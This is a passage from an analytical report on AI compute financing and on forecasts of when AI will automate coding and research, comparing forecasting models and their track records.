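The CSET calculation gave the latest date by which one growth rate would end, but it could not be used to predict the next rate. Nesov's argument has a similar gap. He shows that spending on training systems can't keep growing 2.35x a year for long without much higher earnings, but his 1.4x figure applies only if spending stops growing.

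### Spending has overtaken cash flow

The largest cloud companies pay for much of the hardware that AI developers use. Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts total $720–740 billion. Analysts' consensus for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

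Until this year, the companies could pay for all of this out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. Epoch AI calculated that from 2023 to early 2026, capital spending at these four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year, while operating cash flow grew 23%. It correctly projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In From Operations* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in the first nine months of the year, the five companies had $556.9 billion in capital spending and $542.9 billion in operating cash flow. Spending had never before exceeded cash flow in data going back to 2011.

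Spending overtook cash flow at some companies sooner than the trend suggested. Epoch AI had expected this to happen at Alphabet, Google's parent, in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's spending exceeded its cash flow in both the second and third quarters of 2026, and Meta's did in the third. Cash flow varies with the season, so single quarters can mislead, but the financial pressure is growing.

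None of the five companies is close to running out of money. Meta still holds over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). Microsoft's cash flow of $58 billion covered its third-quarter spending of $39 billion. The companies have also saved cash by cutting share buybacks from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion over nine months, but they can't cut buybacks by that much again.

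Money for further growth at this pace has to come from lenders, shareholders or higher earnings. Alphabet raised about $29 billion in debt and $12.4 billion from share sales in the third quarter, and in October Microsoft priced $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*, citing Binance Research, puts AI-related dollar bonds at about $419 billion by mid-October, 90% more than in all of 2025, though neither is a strong source for the bond market. Shareholders are less keen. Meta's shares fell 7% the day after it reported results, although revenue beat expectations.

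Revenue from AI is also growing quickly. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue rose 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion. Epoch AI's projection did not directly model how AI revenue might raise future cash flow, so it may be too pessimistic about later years.

### Lending to AI developers

OpenAI and Anthropic can't pay for their expansion out of profits, so they rely on outside funding. Anthropic's case suggests that plenty is available for now. When the company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue began to grow rapidly.

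Investors committed $34.5 billion of this to a company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money by selling the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from TPU sales, covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion it doesn't support pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are repaid last. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if their tenant defaults.

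Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The case also weakens Edelman and Ho's description of investors as cautious, since these lenders committed money well before they could know how much the new capacity would earn.

This financing is weaker evidence about 2030. The debt on the chips and buildings comes to about $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the $50 billion that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has given as an upper figure, according to The Information. Broadcom and the lead investors hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way through 2028, which would take around $900 billion. The guarantees also come from suppliers that themselves depend on the AI boom. If demand for AI fell sharply, Anthropic's ability to pay, the resale value of the chips and Broadcom's income would fall together.

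OpenAI's finances are harder to assess, because the figures are unaudited company projections or come from anonymous sources. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, summarises a Financial Times report on a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. In it, the company projects:

- about $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030
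- revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from roughly $36 billion in 2026
- a total cash shortfall of $278 billion over the five years

In February, OpenAI had given investors a target of around $600 billion, though that figure may have covered less. More recent reports suggest its costs are running ahead of plan. Anonymous sources cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) say OpenAI will burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than an earlier figure, and another $40 billion in 2027. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the same report includes a forecast that revenue will triple to $105 billion in 2027.

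### Signs of unsold capacity

AI companies often have to buy computing capacity before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes. For most of 2026, the danger was having too little, but in late November The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, which relays details of that report, quotes an unnamed executive who saw some multi-year rental prices fall 30–40% within weeks. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of attendees were sellers and 23% were buyers. Brokers say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

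The drop may have little to do with demand for AI. New US export rules have cut off Chinese customers, leaving data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare chips that they are trying to rent to Americans. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7% in November to $7.19, which was still above the $4.55 of a year earlier. Most computing capacity is also sold under long private contracts that these prices don't cover.

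A few weeks of lower prices don't show that the boom is ending, but a longer fall would matter a lot because lenders count on the chips as collateral. If chips lost value faster than expected, new loans would become more expensive just as companies needed more of them.

### How much would AI have to earn?

OpenAI's figures give a rough estimate of the revenue needed to keep compute growing until 2030. Suppose it spends $50 billion on compute in 2026 and each dollar buys 1.4x as much compute every year as the year before. For its compute to grow 4x a year, spending has to grow 4 / 1.4 ≈ 2.9x a year. The last column shows how fast revenue would have to grow from $36 billion to cover the 2030 compute bill alone.

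| Growth in compute per year | Growth in spending per year | Compute spending in 2030 | Revenue growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x (OpenAI's recent rate) | 2.9x | $3.3 trillion | 3.1x |
| 3.3x (Nesov's trend for training systems) | 2.35x | $1.5 trillion | 2.6x |
| 2.3x (OpenAI's July projection) | 1.65x | $370 billion | 1.8x |
| 1.4x (flat spending) | 1x | $50 billion | 1.1x |

The third row assumes that spending grows from $50 billion at the rate needed for the five-year total to reach $856 billion. If the projection and the $50 billion cover roughly the same costs, OpenAI is planning for its compute growth to slow from about 4x a year to 2.3x, even though it expects its revenue to rise almost tenfold.

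Revenue can triple in a year. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose about fivefold in the first five months of 2026, to more than $47 billion. Tripling every year for four years is much harder. The first row of the table would require one company to reach $3.3 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, about 3% of the world's current economic output.

The largest training systems could stay on trend for longer than total compute if they took a growing share of compute spending. Leasing a $770 billion system over five years would cost at least $154 billion a year, or 42% of the spending in the third row. By the same calculation, a $25 billion system takes about 10% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2026. OpenAI could therefore just about afford Nesov's 2030 system if its revenue projection came true, but it would have much less compute left for experiments and customers, and somebody would still have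 to raise the $770 billion in advance. After that, there would be little room to increase the share further.

The cloud companies face a similar problem at a slower rate of growth. If the five companies' capital spending kept rising 70% a year from its 2026 level, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030, while their cash flow, growing 23% a year, would reach about $1.7 trillion. Even then, the compute they buy would grow only about 2.4x a year, close to the current growth in chip sales. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers can no longer take a larger share of the world's compute, 4x annual growth would require total AI capital spending to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It would then exceed $8 trillion in 2030, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

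A shortage of money will probably not stop the current growth before 2028, because loans are available and much of the construction is under way. Between 2028 and 2030, growth in the leading developers' total compute looks likely to slow to 2x to 2.5x a year, even if AI revenue keeps rising quickly. If lenders lost confidence and spending could rise only as fast as cash flow has, the compute bought each year would be about 1.7x the amount bought the year before.

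## What dates do compute-based models give, and how accurate have they been?

Most compute-based forecasts from 2026 give dates between 2027 and the early 2030s, while the best-known forecast from 2020 gave a date around 2050 for transformative AI. Effective compute grew faster than the earlier forecasters expected, and later forecasters also lowered their estimates of the compute required. The forecasts use different thresholds, so an earlier date isn't always a bolder forecast.

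### From a range of requirements to a date

Cotra used a probability distribution for R, so she calculated a probability for each year. She estimated the largest training run that anyone would pay for in that year, in 2020-equivalent FLOP, and the probability was the share of her distribution that fell below that estimate. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that this share reached about 46% in 2050 and that Cotra gave 2050 as her overall median. Astral Codex Ten gives the median as 2053. Both can be right, since a model that reaches 46% in 2050 would pass 50% a few years later. In August 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040.

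The Direct Approach estimates a compute requirement, and the date formula converts it into a date. In the worked case, the ceiling on the requirement was 6 × 10^32 FLOP with 2022 algorithms. If algorithms improved 3x a year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which left a gap of 4.6 orders of magnitude as of July 2025. Effective compute would close that gap by early 2030 if it grew 10.7x a year, or by early 2033 if it grew 4x a year. Barnett's own range of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP gives dates from 2027 to 2032 at the faster rate. Because the method puts a ceiling on the requirement, these are latest dates, and they hold only if growth continues.

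### Letting AI speed up the work

Davidson's 2023 model adds a feedback loop. It divides research on chips and algorithms into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. This speeds up the research, which makes effective compute grow even faster. With Davidson's settings, AI could do all cognitive tasks by around 2040, though Astral Codex Ten gives the date as 2043.

The 2025 update to this model used faster growth in compute and algorithms and a lower requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The faster growth alone moved the predicted date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032. Together, they moved it to late 2028.

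The update then slowed the growth of compute from 2025 onwards to account for the cost of ever larger data centres, and slowed algorithmic progress by half as much. It gives three scenarios, in which full automation arrives in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, and a mean of 2030. One scenario combines favourable guesses about everything and another combines unfavourable ones, so 2026 to 2035 isn't a confidence interval.

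### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years. In December 2025 the group released the AI Futures Model, which works roughly like this:

1. The forecaster sets the effective compute that an automated coder needs. The first version did this by extending METR's time horizons to some chosen length. Kokotajlo chose three years at 80% success.
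2. The forecaster also supplies yearly figures for the leading developer's compute and human staff. Both grow more slowly the further the AI Futures Project looks ahead.
3. The model adds together the coding done by people and by AI, and combines it with the compute available for experiments. It multiplies the result by "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
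4. This research effort improves the algorithms, with each improvement harder to find than the last. Better algorithms and more training compute together raise effective compute.
5. More effective compute lets AI do more of the coding and gives it better research taste, and the model returns to step 3.

The group runs the simulation with different parameter values to get a spread of dates. In December, the model gave a median of late 2030 for an automated coder, using values chosen by Eli Lifland, one of its developers. He set his own forecast later, at mid-2032, to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of data. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo's median was around the end of 2029.

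The long tail comes partly from step 2. If an automated coder hasn't arrived by the early 2030s, compute and staff are growing more slowly by then, so each further order of magnitude takes longer.

### Kwa's simpler version

Thomas Kwa of METR thought this model was too complex and too sensitive to one assumption. Depending on whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, the date of an automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which he published in February 2026, cuts the 33 parameters to eight and drops time horizons altogether. It has two equations:

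S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of the algorithms and S′ is how fast it rises. L is human research labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so at 99% automation each of those gets 100 times as much human labour as before. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute each contribute to research progress, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find.

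The second equation converts effective compute, C × S, into the share of tasks AI can do. E is the effective compute at which that share is half, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and v sets how steep the curve is. The share never quite reaches 100%, which Kwa chose as a cautious assumption.

He starts in January 2026 with algorithms improving 5x a year and AI able to do 25% to 50% of research tasks. Compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x a year in 2030 to 1.25x in 2058, which roughly copies the AI Futures Model. Human staff doubles each year until 2029, then grows 10% a year.

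A hand calculation with values from the middle of his ranges shows where the date comes from. Take f = 37.5% and 1/v = 2.85. Reaching 99% then requires effective compute to grow by a factor of

e^(2.85 × (ln(0.99/0.01) − ln(0.375/0.625))) ≈ 2 million

or 6.3 orders of magnitude. At 2.6 × 5 = 13x a year, 3.3 of them are covered by the start of 2029. The other three take about three years at 2 × 5 = 10x a year, so the threshold falls around the end of 2031.

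Kwa's full model gives a median in 2032, which he describes as both "mid" and "late" in the year. The hand calculation gives an earlier date because it assumes algorithms keep improving 5x a year, while in his simulations that rate tends to fall as improvements get harder to find. Slower compute growth after 2029 delays the hand-calculated date by only about four months. The delay would be longer in the full model, where compute also helps to improve algorithms.

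The date depends most on β and v. Raising β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median to 2034. Kwa finds that dates after 2036 require both a high β and slow automation. He thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That claim seems too strong, because he calls his model's inputs educated guesses and spent only about 15 hours building the model and writing it up. The model's agreement with the AI Futures Model is also weak support for either, because he borrowed much of the structure and the later compute figures from the AI Futures Model.

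### How the forecasts moved in 2026

By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes this partly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because of Claude Opus 4.6's performance, he also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, the lower requirement alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

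In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a simple version, in which uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's estimates are an uplift of 2x now, a doubling every five months, and 20x for an automated coder:

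5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, but nobody knows the present uplift well. A METR experiment found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in a survey. The date moves to May 2029 if the starting uplift is 1.2x and to September 2027 if it is 4x.

In the full model, automation also speeds up the trend, and Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. Brendan Halstead, the third author, gave January 2029 and Lifland gave January 2030. All three dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The AI Futures Project had not updated the compute and staffing figures since December, although Halstead now expected more spending on data centres than he had then.

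The November revision was much larger. It started from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, it contributed a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7x. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, kept only the simulations that matched the speedup and got a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect that milestone in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

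These dates are less secure than the earlier ones. The filtered result comes from simulations that were very unlikely under the model three months earlier, and the group couldn't confidently explain why the model had been wrong. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were only 1.3x, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2x. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who found METR's published report "missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions.

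Other data suggest slower progress. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real tasks AI could do inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. Zvi agrees in *Quickly, There's No Time* that dates should move earlier, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. That estimate seems easier to defend on this evidence.

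The November revision came from one company's measured pace of progress. The models used compute mainly to project that pace forwards, and new compute figures had almost no effect on the revision.

### The dates side by side

| Forecast | Threshold | Main inputs | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Six brain-based anchors; affordable compute | 2050 | About 46% by 2050 |
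| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Updated version of the same model | 2040 | Not given |
| Direct Approach, worked case | 10,000 tokens that pass for an expert's | 6 × 10^32 FLOP; 10.7x growth a year | Early 2030, as a latest date | 2027 to 2032 for Barnett's range |
| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive tasks | 10^36 FLOP; feedback from automation | 2040 or 2043 | Not given |
| 2025 update of Davidson | Full economic automation | 2 × 10^32 FLOP; about 12x growth a year, then slower | 2030 | 2026 to 2035 across scenarios |
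| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Time horizons; compute growth that slows | End of 2029 (Kokotajlo), mid-2032 (Lifland) | Mid-2027 to 2085 (Lifland, 80%) |
| Kwa, February 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks | 13x growth a year at first; slower compute after 2029 | 2032 | Early to mid-2030s in most simulations |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Automated coder | Coding uplift, revenue and time horizons | November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead), January 2030 (Lifland) | January 2027 to April 2030 (Kokotajlo, 80%); June 2027 to October 2070 (Lifland, 80%) |
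| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace | 2027 | February 2027 to mid-2028 across methods |

Some of these dates are compatible, since a company could have an automated coder in 2028 and still be years away from AI that can do every cognitive task. But a superhuman AI researcher is a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, so Lifland's move from January 2030 for the coder to 2027 for the researcher is a bigger change than the three-year difference in dates.

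His forecasts have also moved later. In April 2025, his median date for AI that surpasses top human experts was 2031. It moved to 2033 that July and to 2035 in November, as the group corrected its earlier model and built the new one. It moved earlier again during 2026. The group's 2025 revisions came more from changes to the models than from new evidence about AI.

### Scoring the 2020 forecast

Scott Alexander's review in Astral Codex Ten compares the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson expected with later estimates from Epoch AI. Both forecasters came close on spending and price-performance, which together cover most of the data-centre boom, but they didn't account for training runs getting longer. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3x a year, while Epoch AI estimated 3x. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x they had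 forecast. After five years at that rate, developers had about 230 times as much effective compute as forecast, an amount the forecast didn't expect until late 2029.

Dividing the forecast's combined growth rate of 3.6x a year by the 1.3x for algorithms leaves about 2.8x a year for training compute. Alexander's table puts the actual growth of training compute at 3.6x. On those figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the total error on a log scale. But Epoch AI recommends a figure of 4x to 5x a year for training compute. At 4.5x, algorithms account for a little under two-thirds of the error, and the forecast for training compute was less accurate than the review suggests.

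The 2025 update, the source of Alexander's comparison, gives slightly different growth rates for effective compute, about 2.5x a year in Davidson's original model and about 12x in reality, but they support the same conclusion. The corrected dates differ more. Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in the update the new growth rates alone move the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from the lower requirement, which depends on a guess about how much AI could already do.

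Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was the estimate of 1.7x a year for image classifiers, which she lowered because she expected a transformative model to improve more slowly than narrow programs with clear benchmarks. Keeping the 1.7x would have removed less than a third of her error on algorithmic progress. She called her forecasts for hardware prices the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", but they turned out to be fairly accurate.

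### One date, recomputed

The medium-horizon anchor makes a convenient test, because dropping all the others barely changes Cotra's forecast. It requires 3 × 10^34 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GPT-3 had used about 10^23 in May 2020, so 11.5 orders of magnitude remained. With constant growth, the formula gives:

| Growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years from May 2020 | Date |
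|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Davidson's original model, according to the 2025 update | 28.8 | 2049 |
| 3.6x | The forecasts, according to Alexander | 20.6 | Early 2041 |
| 10.7x | Actual growth, according to Alexander | 11.2 | Mid-2031 |
| 12x | Actual growth, according to the 2025 update | 10.6 | Early 2031 |

If the calculation starts from Grok 4 in July 2025 instead, growth of 10.7x a year gives a date of late 2030, so the result doesn't depend much on the starting model. Cotra's own median is later than the date in the 3.6x row, which suggests that growth in her model slowed in later decades.

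### A complicated model with one or two important inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist had made a similar criticism of Cotra's report, in passages that Astral Codex Ten quotes. He argued that all the work on brains and evolution added little to the assumption that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in chips, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody can eventually afford almost any amount of it. He added, almost as an aside, that the forecast also depended on algorithmic progress, which Cotra had hardly researched. He complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

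Alexander thinks the criticism's general point was right, although Moore's law was not the weak point. The recomputed dates support him. Much of Cotra's report is about the anchors, but an error in one lightly researched growth rate moved the date by several years.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identified a related problem, which is that Cotra's final spread of dates was too narrow because she gave the compute requirement a wide distribution but used single values for other important quantities, such as algorithmic efficiency. By Alexander's account, she gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Varying the growth rates as well would have made early dates more likely and shown readers which number to check first.

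### What nobody can score yet

There is no agreement that any transformative threshold has been crossed, so the track record covers inputs but leaves most of the dates untested. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that the field has no resolved forecasts with which to calibrate its methods. Moravec's date of 2010 passed without the predicted event, though in 1999 he had already moved it to 2040. The 2025 update's aggressive scenario, with full automation in 2026, is about to fail in the same way. Forecasts for 2030 and 2050 can't yet fail this way because those years haven't passed.

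Alexander is therefore comparing one forecast with others when he says Cotra's date was about twenty years too late. He says that the corrected 2030 "matches the current vibes", but many current forecasters use the same Epoch AI estimates, so their agreement is not an independent test. The compute requirement hasn't been tested at all. If transformative AI arrived in 2050, Cotra's date would have been right because she had underestimated both the growth of effective compute and the amount needed, and the two errors had offset each other.

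A more detailed scenario makes intermediate predictions, some of which can be checked within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 was about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and later data raised this to about 75%. At that pace, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The percentage is rough because they graded their own work and had to choose how to weight very different predictions.

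### Why expert panels give later dates

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047, at least a decade later than most dates from compute-based models. The gap is partly because the survey asked when AI would outperform people at every task, which takes more than automating coding or AI research. The answers also predate reasoning models. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date from a survey one year before, and the date for automating all occupations was 48 years earlier.

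In a 2022 forecasting tournament, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting world events) and 89 experts on catastrophic risks forecast several inputs to Cotra's model, including hardware prices, spending on the largest training run and the efficiency of image classifiers. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into the model and got a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Cotra's inputs had given 46% by 2050, so the superforecasters' slower growth rates explain a large part of the difference.

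They don't explain all of it, because the superforecasters' own overall dates were even later. Many of them evidently doubted that enough compute would produce transformative AI, or that such AI would transform the economy quickly. Their median probability of a year of economic growth above 15% by 2100 was 2.75%, compared with 19% for the experts.

By 2023, Epoch AI's data showed that several of the panel's inputs were inaccurate, even though the participants had estimated them two years after Cotra and for an earlier date. This weakens the case for the panel's later dates to the extent that they relied on slow growth in compute, but it doesn't affect the panel's doubts about what the compute would achieve.

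*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the central estimates of prediction markets in the 2030s, alongside those of the compute-based models, even though the markets don't start from a compute calculation. Traders can revise a price within days of a new result, whereas a survey median stays fixed until the next survey. Traders also read the compute-based forecasts, so the markets aren't an independent check on them.

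## How much would a slowdown in compute delay the thresholds?

If compute grew half as fast, a threshold three years away could arrive almost on time or take up to six years. That depends on whether more and better research can make up for the missing compute, and the evidence on that is poor. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, has the most detailed calculation and assumes that it can't. It projects that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029 if OpenAI's compute grows as the company expected in 2025.

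### Why task length might follow compute

The calculation starts from two trends. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's R&D compute also grew at a steady rate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated the compute trend from OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending, with some guesswork about which chips the money bought.

The paper gets from correlation to cause with a theory, which has two equations:

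Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. In the second equation, dA/dt is how fast the algorithms improve, and E is the compute researchers use for experiments. A positive β means that each percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last, and λ sets how much additional experiments help.

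In the first equation, the horizon's growth rate equals the growth rate of effective compute times an elasticity, the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation ties the improvement in algorithms back to compute. As algorithms get better, further gains get harder to find, and a steady rate of progress requires ever more experiments. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. The paper puts the half-life of this adjustment at a matter of months. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and

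growth of horizon = elasticity × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving growth means going from 4x a year to 2x. The horizon and compute both grew steadily in the past, so the factor multiplying compute growth must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for the elasticity and 0.95 for λ/β, which combine to give roughly 0.89. If R&D compute grows 3.8x a year, the horizon then grows 3.3x a year, doubling every seven months. If compute growth halved on a log scale, to 1.95x a year, the horizon would double every 14 months.

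The date formula treats algorithmic progress as a separate factor that continues when compute growth slows. In this theory, algorithmic progress depends on compute, because compute is needed for experiments as well as for training runs. If compute growth falls from 4x to 2x a year, algorithmic progress falls from 3.7x to 1.9x, and growth in effective compute falls from about 15x to less than 4x.

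The theory leaves out researchers altogether. In an appendix, the paper adds human staff, whose numbers at OpenAI have grown 1.6x a year, and finds that halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. (The appendix seems to swap the weights of labour and compute in the study it draws on. With compute growing 3.7x a year, the result is about 43% one way round and 47% the other, so the slip hardly matters.)

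### The test on two model families

If the elasticity is constant, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should show a straight line for models built with the same methods, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families, which each come in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and measured Llama's directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

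The data had 30 points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. Once each combination of family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models did somewhat worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same loss, which raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%.

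Ten times the training compute makes the horizon only about 2.8 times as long. Combined with the past growth of horizons and compute, this implies that algorithms improved about 3.5x a year. That is close to the popular figure of 3x, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x.

This is decent evidence for the first equation but none for the second. The models in each family share the same algorithms, so comparing them can't show whether algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute. Halving compute growth would halve progress only if it does.

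### The projected delays

For future compute, the paper uses OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumes that growth afterwards stays at its 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. This delays a one-month horizon at 50% success by four years, from 2029 to 2033, and a one-month horizon at 80% success by seven years.

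The delays could be longer if each extra order of magnitude of compute helps less than the last. A slightly curved line with this property fits the Llama and Qwen data better than a straight one (R² of 0.972), and it increases the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven. Two model families are weak evidence for a curve, but the result shows that the estimated delay depends heavily on whether the slope stays constant.

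Other assumptions about compute give shorter delays. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used the size of planned data centres to estimate horizons in 2030–2032, and expected them to be above one month at 50% success but below one month at 80%. OpenAI has also raised its spending plans since 2025. Its July 2026 projection implies that its compute will grow about 2.3x a year until 2030, about 60% of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If horizon growth slows in proportion to compute growth, a threshold three years away on the old trend would arrive a little under two years late.

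### Why later thresholds slip further

A slowdown delays only the part of the journey that is left when it begins. Suppose, for illustration, that horizon growth halves in January 2028. A threshold due in July 2028 on the old trend had six months to go, which become twelve, so it arrives six months late. One due in January 2030 arrives in January 2032, and one due in January 2033 arrives in January 2038. In general,

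delay = (1/k − 1) × time that was left

where k is the new growth rate as a fraction of the old. If k is a half, the delay equals the time that was left. If k is a quarter, it is three times as long.

Requiring higher reliability lengthens the delay, as requiring a longer task does. A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon, so it reaches one month at a later date, and more of the growth needed to get there happens during the slowdown.

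### Did horizons in 2026 follow compute?

Time horizons have recently grown much faster than the trend of doubling every seven months. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* puts growth at about 10x a year now, compared with about 3x before 2024. In the summer of 2025, Grok 4's estimated horizon was about 108 minutes. At the seven-month rate, the horizon would have reached less than five hours by May 2026, but METR reported at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview that month.

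Faster growth in compute can't explain this. Even if R&D compute sped up from 4x a year to 5x, the theory would predict horizon growth only 16% faster on a logarithmic scale, but the actual rate roughly doubled. With the slope measured on Llama and Qwen, effective compute would have to grow about 160x a year for the horizon to grow 10x a year. If training compute grew 5x, algorithms would have to account for the other 32x, but the second equation predicts less than 5x.

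*METR Time Horizons* attributes the jump to reinforcement learning and describes the gain as "essentially 'for free'", because compute costs rose no faster than before. After two years at the new pace, horizons would be about ten times longer than the old trend implied. The post concludes that AI capabilities depend less on compute than people had believed. Its author's best guess was that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, which would fit a one-off boost from reinforcement learning. The evidence so far is mixed. Growth on Anthropic's internal measure of capability has sped up since then, while Naam's data on real tasks at OpenAI show slower growth.

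The 2026 data are therefore evidence against the theory as a complete account of progress. They are much weaker evidence about what a slowdown would do, because growth in compute has not slowed. A new method can improve capability at every level of compute and still leave further progress dependent on compute.

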